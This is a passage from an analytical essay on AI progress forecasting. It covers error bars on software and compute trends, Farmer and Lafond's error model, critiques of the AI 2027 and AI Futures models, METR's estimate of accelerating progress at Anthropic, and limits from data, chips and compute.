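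This makes the 2012 software trend look much better. It was about right for models of a fixed, small size, and it failed mainly because models grew. Much of the error in the software forecast therefore came from the error in the spending forecast, and counting the two as separate failures exaggerates how many things the forecaster got wrong. The larger budgets still needed the transformer to be effective, so they don't account for the 2.2 orders of magnitude on their own.

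The argument has a different effect for a forecaster in 2020, who already knew about the transformer. Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year covers 58% of the yearly progress, in orders of magnitude, if progress was 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found for recipes and data together. It covers only 24% if progress was threefold a year, the usual estimate. Using Patel and Han's figure instead of the usual one would reduce her five-year error on algorithms from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.4.

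There is good evidence that this goes too far. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both transformers trained with similar compute, so more compute can't explain the two- to fivefold yearly improvement between them. Some of it probably comes from post-training and from learning on the outputs of larger models, neither of which Patel and Han tested. Cotra's rate was therefore too low, though perhaps by less than the standard figures suggest.

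### RLHF and reasoning training

The calculations so far leave out post-training. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which RLHF does little to improve. Their data ends before reasoning training reached frontier models in 2024.

Adding RLHF to the sum gives an unreliable answer. The two estimates of its gain, 520-fold and 3,900-fold, add 2.7 and 3.6 orders of magnitude to the total. The first lowers the 2012 forecaster's share to 17–31%, and the second lowers it to 16–29%. Either estimate would make RLHF's gain larger than the transformer's, but only because preference ratings barely improve with model size.

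Reasoning training is easier to include. Extending the main calculation to 2025 at the same rates gives total growth of 13.4 orders of magnitude, of which the forecaster still covers 21% to 38%. Ho and Berg's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning training adds 1.0 order of magnitude and lowers that share to between 19% and 35%. Their highest estimate, a hundredfold gain, lowers it to between 18% and 33%. Reasoning training has probably added more since the first reasoning models, but there is no reliable figure for how much. Epoch AI lists only one estimate of the yearly rate of progress in post-training, a threefold gain, which Anthropic gave informally and did not explain.

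These corrections amount to only one or two orders of magnitude out of a total of 13, but their effect on what AI systems can do is much larger. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend of 6 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have predicted only 43% of the later rise, which was 14 points a year. That forecaster would already have known about the transformer, web-scale text and RLHF, and would have had an accurate trend in spending.

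The index overstates how much progress forecasts left out for AI in general, because it relies heavily on mathematics and programming. But for those two subjects, a forecast made a few months before o1 left out more than half of the progress that followed.

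## What the past misses imply for error bars today

A forecast of AI progress can miss because growth varies from year to year, because the forecaster misjudges the average rate, or because a new factor changes the rate partway through. These errors build up at different speeds, so an interval that is wide enough for next year may be far too narrow for 2040.

### How errors grow in other technologies

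Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how fast such errors grow for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so one bad year raises the expected cost above the old trend in every later year.

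Suppose a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift and extends it τ years ahead. Independent shocks add up to a variance proportional to τ. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance is proportional to τ². Apart from a correction for short records, the total is

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. With 12 years of data, shocks account for 80% of the variance in a three-year forecast but only a third in a 24-year forecast.

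Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making about 6,400 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a version of the formula that allows for this correlation matched the errors well, though Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to fit them.

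The measured errors include cases where a trend broke. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. However, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, such as nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies those would be, so errors for a technology that merely looks promising are probably larger than the measured ones.

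Cotra could have used this formula in 2020. Her main source showed image recognition becoming 68% more efficient each year over seven years. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a K of about 0.4 for 68% a year. With correlated shocks, the central forecast is a 13-fold gain over five years, with a 90% interval from 0.6-fold (a loss of efficiency) to about 280-fold. Actual progress is usually estimated at threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years, which is within that interval. Extrapolating the fastest trend she cited would have given only 25-fold.

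The result is sensitive to K, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line lowers the upper end to about 140-fold. With either fit, the formula comes much closer to covering the outcome than the spread of published rates did. Several studies can report similar rates and still all describe an unusually slow period, or a task that was unusually easy to measure.

### When nobody knows the current rate

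Farmer and Lafond had yearly price records for solar panels, whereas AI researchers have to infer past software efficiency and disagree about it. For a technology that improves threefold a year, with 11 years of price records, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an 80% interval of about two- to fivefold a year for the underlying rate of improvement. Anson Ho's 80% interval for recent software progress is 2- to 50-fold.

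If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows between 8-fold and 200-fold a year. A 10,000-fold rise, or four orders of magnitude, then takes 4.4 years at the slow end (4/log<sub>10</sub>(8)) and 1.7 years at the fast end (4/log<sub>10</sub>(200)). At Ho's central rate of tenfold a year for software, it takes 2.5 years.

The same uncertainty looks much larger in a forecast of how much progress will occur by a given date than in a forecast of when a given level will be reached. After three years, effective compute has grown 512-fold at the slow end and 8 million-fold at the fast end. A forecaster who predicts dates can look far more precise than one who predicts levels, even if they agree about everything.

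This calculation assumes that each rate stays constant for the whole period. Yearly shocks or a change in trend would widen the interval further.

### The chance of another change of trend

Scott Alexander cites two changes of trend in 16 years, one in training compute from about 2010 and one in time horizons from 2024. That is an average of one every eight years. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e<sup>−5/8</sup>, or 46%.

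That figure is only an illustration, because two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 90% interval for a count of two runs from 0.36 to 6.3 events, which puts the five-year chance anywhere from 11% to 86%. The count also starts in 2010, at a change of trend, which makes such changes look more common than they are. Counting only the later change gives a 27% chance, while counting both and adding the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic gives 61%.

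People also identify trend changes in hindsight, using the measures that show them most clearly. The 2024 change is clear in mathematics and programming tests but absent from training compute. Someone who looked at enough measures could probably find more changes, including slowdowns that nobody thought worth naming.

Even so, a model with fixed growth rates implies a zero chance of a change, which is surely too low. How much this matters depends on the length of the forecast. In the 2.5-year case above, there is about a 27% chance of a change before effective compute has risen 10,000-fold. The rise would take 1.9 years if the pace doubled halfway through, or 3.75 years if it halved at that point. Both fall inside the range of 1.7 to 4.4 years that results from uncertainty about today's rate. For forecasts of a few years, better measurements of current software progress would therefore help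 more than guesses about the next invention.

The same arithmetic gives an average of nearly four changes of trend over 30 years, the span of Cotra's original forecast, and today's rate is a poor guide to the rate after the last change. If a forecaster takes K from records that already include broken trends, adding the full allowance for new breaks would count some surprises twice.

### Shifting the centre or widening the interval

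Most quantitative forecasts made between 2020 and 2023 underestimated the speed of AI progress. Measured in orders of magnitude, effective compute grew 1.5 times as much as Cotra had forecast up to 2025 and 3.7 times as much as the superforecasters' 2022 medians implied. *AI 2027* overestimated the speed, and measured progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as it predicted.

Applying those ratios to the 2.5-year forecast gives a range from about eight months to just under four years. The short end is hard to believe because many superforecasters started from outdated prices and costs, a mistake that a forecaster who starts from current measurements has already corrected.

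The direction of the errors depended on how people made their forecasts. Forecasts that were too slow estimated progress from its inputs, but either left some out or assumed growth rates below those already recorded. *AI 2027* instead started from recent trends and added a growing speed-up from AI doing research. Forecasters who assume rates below current measurements, or who leave out new methods as a driver of progress, should therefore move their whole forecast earlier.

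The case for such a shift is much weaker when a forecast extends a trend in abilities. The trend in time horizons since 2019 already includes the gains from RLHF and reasoning training, so an extra allowance for inventions of that size would count them twice. Farmer and Lafond's results also give no reason to expect trend forecasts to be too slow. For these forecasts, the better correction is a wider interval on both sides.

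The grading of *AI 2027* shows the risk of shifting a forecast because of one recent miss. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the actual pace to 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. On that measure, at least, anyone who had slowed their forecast by a third in February would have had to reverse the change within the year.

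Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which cost falls as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Both methods extrapolate from the same history, so a break from the past trend affects both.

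### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasters can also hide uncertainty by fixing the parameter that matters most. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) made this objection to the calculations behind the scenario, and Hobbhahn had already made it about Cotra's fixed halving times.

One version of the *AI 2027* model, which its forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When one Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

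The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5% the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months. The original model varied the initial doubling time, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, and across that interval the curve reaches infinity after 25 to 90 months. But the model used exactly 10% in every run and also fixed the starting horizon. Lifland later added uncertainty to the 10%.

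titotal also warned that the fast growth in horizons since 2024 might be noise or a temporary bump. That now looks unlikely, because METR's November 2026 results still show a doubling every 3.6 months. The objection to the shape of the curve has held up better. By late 2026 the curve's doubling time should have fallen to about 2.7 months, and public models show no such fall.

The total growth so far fits both a steady trend and an accelerating one. The accelerating curve gives five doublings in its first 18 months, and so does a steady doubling time of 3.6 months. Over the following 27 months, the steady trend adds about seven and a half more doublings, enough to take METR's current horizon from a working week to between three and four working years, while the accelerating curve goes to infinity. A forecast can therefore match the data closely for a year and a half even though its later dates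 depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### The AI Futures Model and GATE

The forecasters replaced that calculation in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company, when it could match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly AI would improve after that. It accounts for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI's own contribution to research. Data support only some of its parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

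The new model put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it treated AI-driven research differently and less because of new evidence about AI. This is a reason for caution about simulated intervals in general. Drawing thousands of parameter values shows how much the date varies within one model, but not how much it would change under a different model, which in this case was several years.

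Eli Lifland allowed for this by adjusting the model's forecast by hand. With his parameters, the model's median for automated coding was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He chose later dates because an earlier adjustment in that direction seemed to have been right. That is one case, and the evidence since then has favoured earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

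GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, predicts human-level AI in 2034 at its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project. Davidson's model, with updated growth rates, predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The two dates are not independent, because both models estimate the required compute the way Cotra's does and add a similar account of AI speeding up research. If that shared estimate is off by several orders of magnitude, both dates will be wrong in the same direction.

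*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

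The date is less certain than the arithmetic because it depends on the current speed-up, for which estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo thought it could be as low as 1.04, while a survey of Anthropic staff in April gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 puts automated coding in spring 2030, and a speed-up of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Brendan Halstead, a coauthor, instead lowered the model's probabilities to allow for unknown factors, from 70% to 60% for automated coding by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for automated coding by 2035. The results on Wright's law support Halstead's caution, since three extrapolations from the same few years can easily all be wrong together.

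### AI systems doing AI research

Within three months, METR found surprisingly fast progress at Anthropic, relying partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

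Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a miss is what one would expect if the interval was too narrow, though one miss doesn't prove that it was.

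The 1.7 estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data put the overall acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. If AI supplied 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution ranges from 1.1 to 2.3. At the low end, there would have been little for the August model to account for. METR adds that much of the evidence it had to withhold could be interpreted in several ways.

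The forecasters nevertheless changed their forecasts a lot, and all of them now expect AI to match the best human researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-times speed-up in May gave a later date, and extrapolating from staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. These dates span more than a year, and most of them would change if METR revised its estimate.

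Other forecasters had already considered an acceleration possible. In a small pilot survey soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the condition that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable. A twofold acceleration at one company doesn't settle whether a threefold one will happen, but 8% now looks low.

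Forecasting is hard partly because AI's ability at research varies so much between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On typical work inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 equals nearly 16 months of progress. Anyone forecasting when research will be automated therefore has to judge how much of it resembles each type of task, and misjudging this can move the forecast date by a year or more.

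Some decisions have to be made before that uncertainty shrinks. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. If outside reviewers with access to private data can't tell whether AI has passed a threshold, a public forecast of when it will do so can hardly be accurate to within a few months.

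### Limits on data, chips and power

The drivers that could slow progress are about as hard to measure. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that better data will become harder to get once AI surpasses human experts. Developers can now draw on human experts and existing software, but beyond human level, AI would have to create better examples than any it has seen. It would also have to learn the new techniques it invents without millions of human-written tutorials and programs like those that exist for the transformer.

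Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Steps that would have become shorter over time still do, even if each takes 50% longer. That holds only if the percentage delay stays about the same at every stage, which nobody can yet test. The argument supports moving both ends of a forecast interval later, but it doesn't rule out rapid acceleration.

Chips, investment and electricity could all limit growth in compute. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff shifted that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Compute could also grow faster than the forecasters assumed. By August Halstead expected AI companies to spend more on equipment than he had expected in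 December, when the forecasters last updated the model's inputs.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how fast software improves and how much of that improvement requires growing compute. Forethought suggests that software progress might run half as fast if training compute stayed constant. The table extends the earlier example to these cases. Its second row uses the recent growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. "Half as fast" means half as many orders of magnitude a year.

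| Years for effective compute to rise 10,000-fold | Software improves 2-fold a year | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Compute stays constant, software unaffected | 13.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Compute stays constant, software half as fast | 26.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

Slower growth in chip supply changes the dates only modestly. A complete halt changes them much more, particularly if software progress depends on compute. At the central software rate, the wait rises from 2.5 years to 8. Forecasters usually give compute and software separate ranges and multiply them, which misses this effect because it treats slowdowns in the two as independent. Intervals that account for the link have a longer tail of late dates.

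The same link affects whether AI research can accelerate itself. Epoch AI describes a parameter for the returns to software research, which Davidson's model set at 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. Each improvement in AI researchers brings the next one sooner if the parameter is above 1, but the process fades if it is below 1. Forethought calculates that if software progress is half as fast without growing compute, the parameter also halves, which would reduce Davidson's value to about 0.6.

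A correction in the opposite direction is nearly as large. Estimates of the parameter mostly assume threefold software progress a year. If the true rate is tenfold and the parameter rises in proportion, it roughly doubles, which would bring Davidson's value back to about 1.3. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if growth stopped. Forecasters should therefore give real weight to both a runaway acceleration and one that fades. A single bell curve centred between them could be wide enough to cover both and still put too much weight on a moderate pace.
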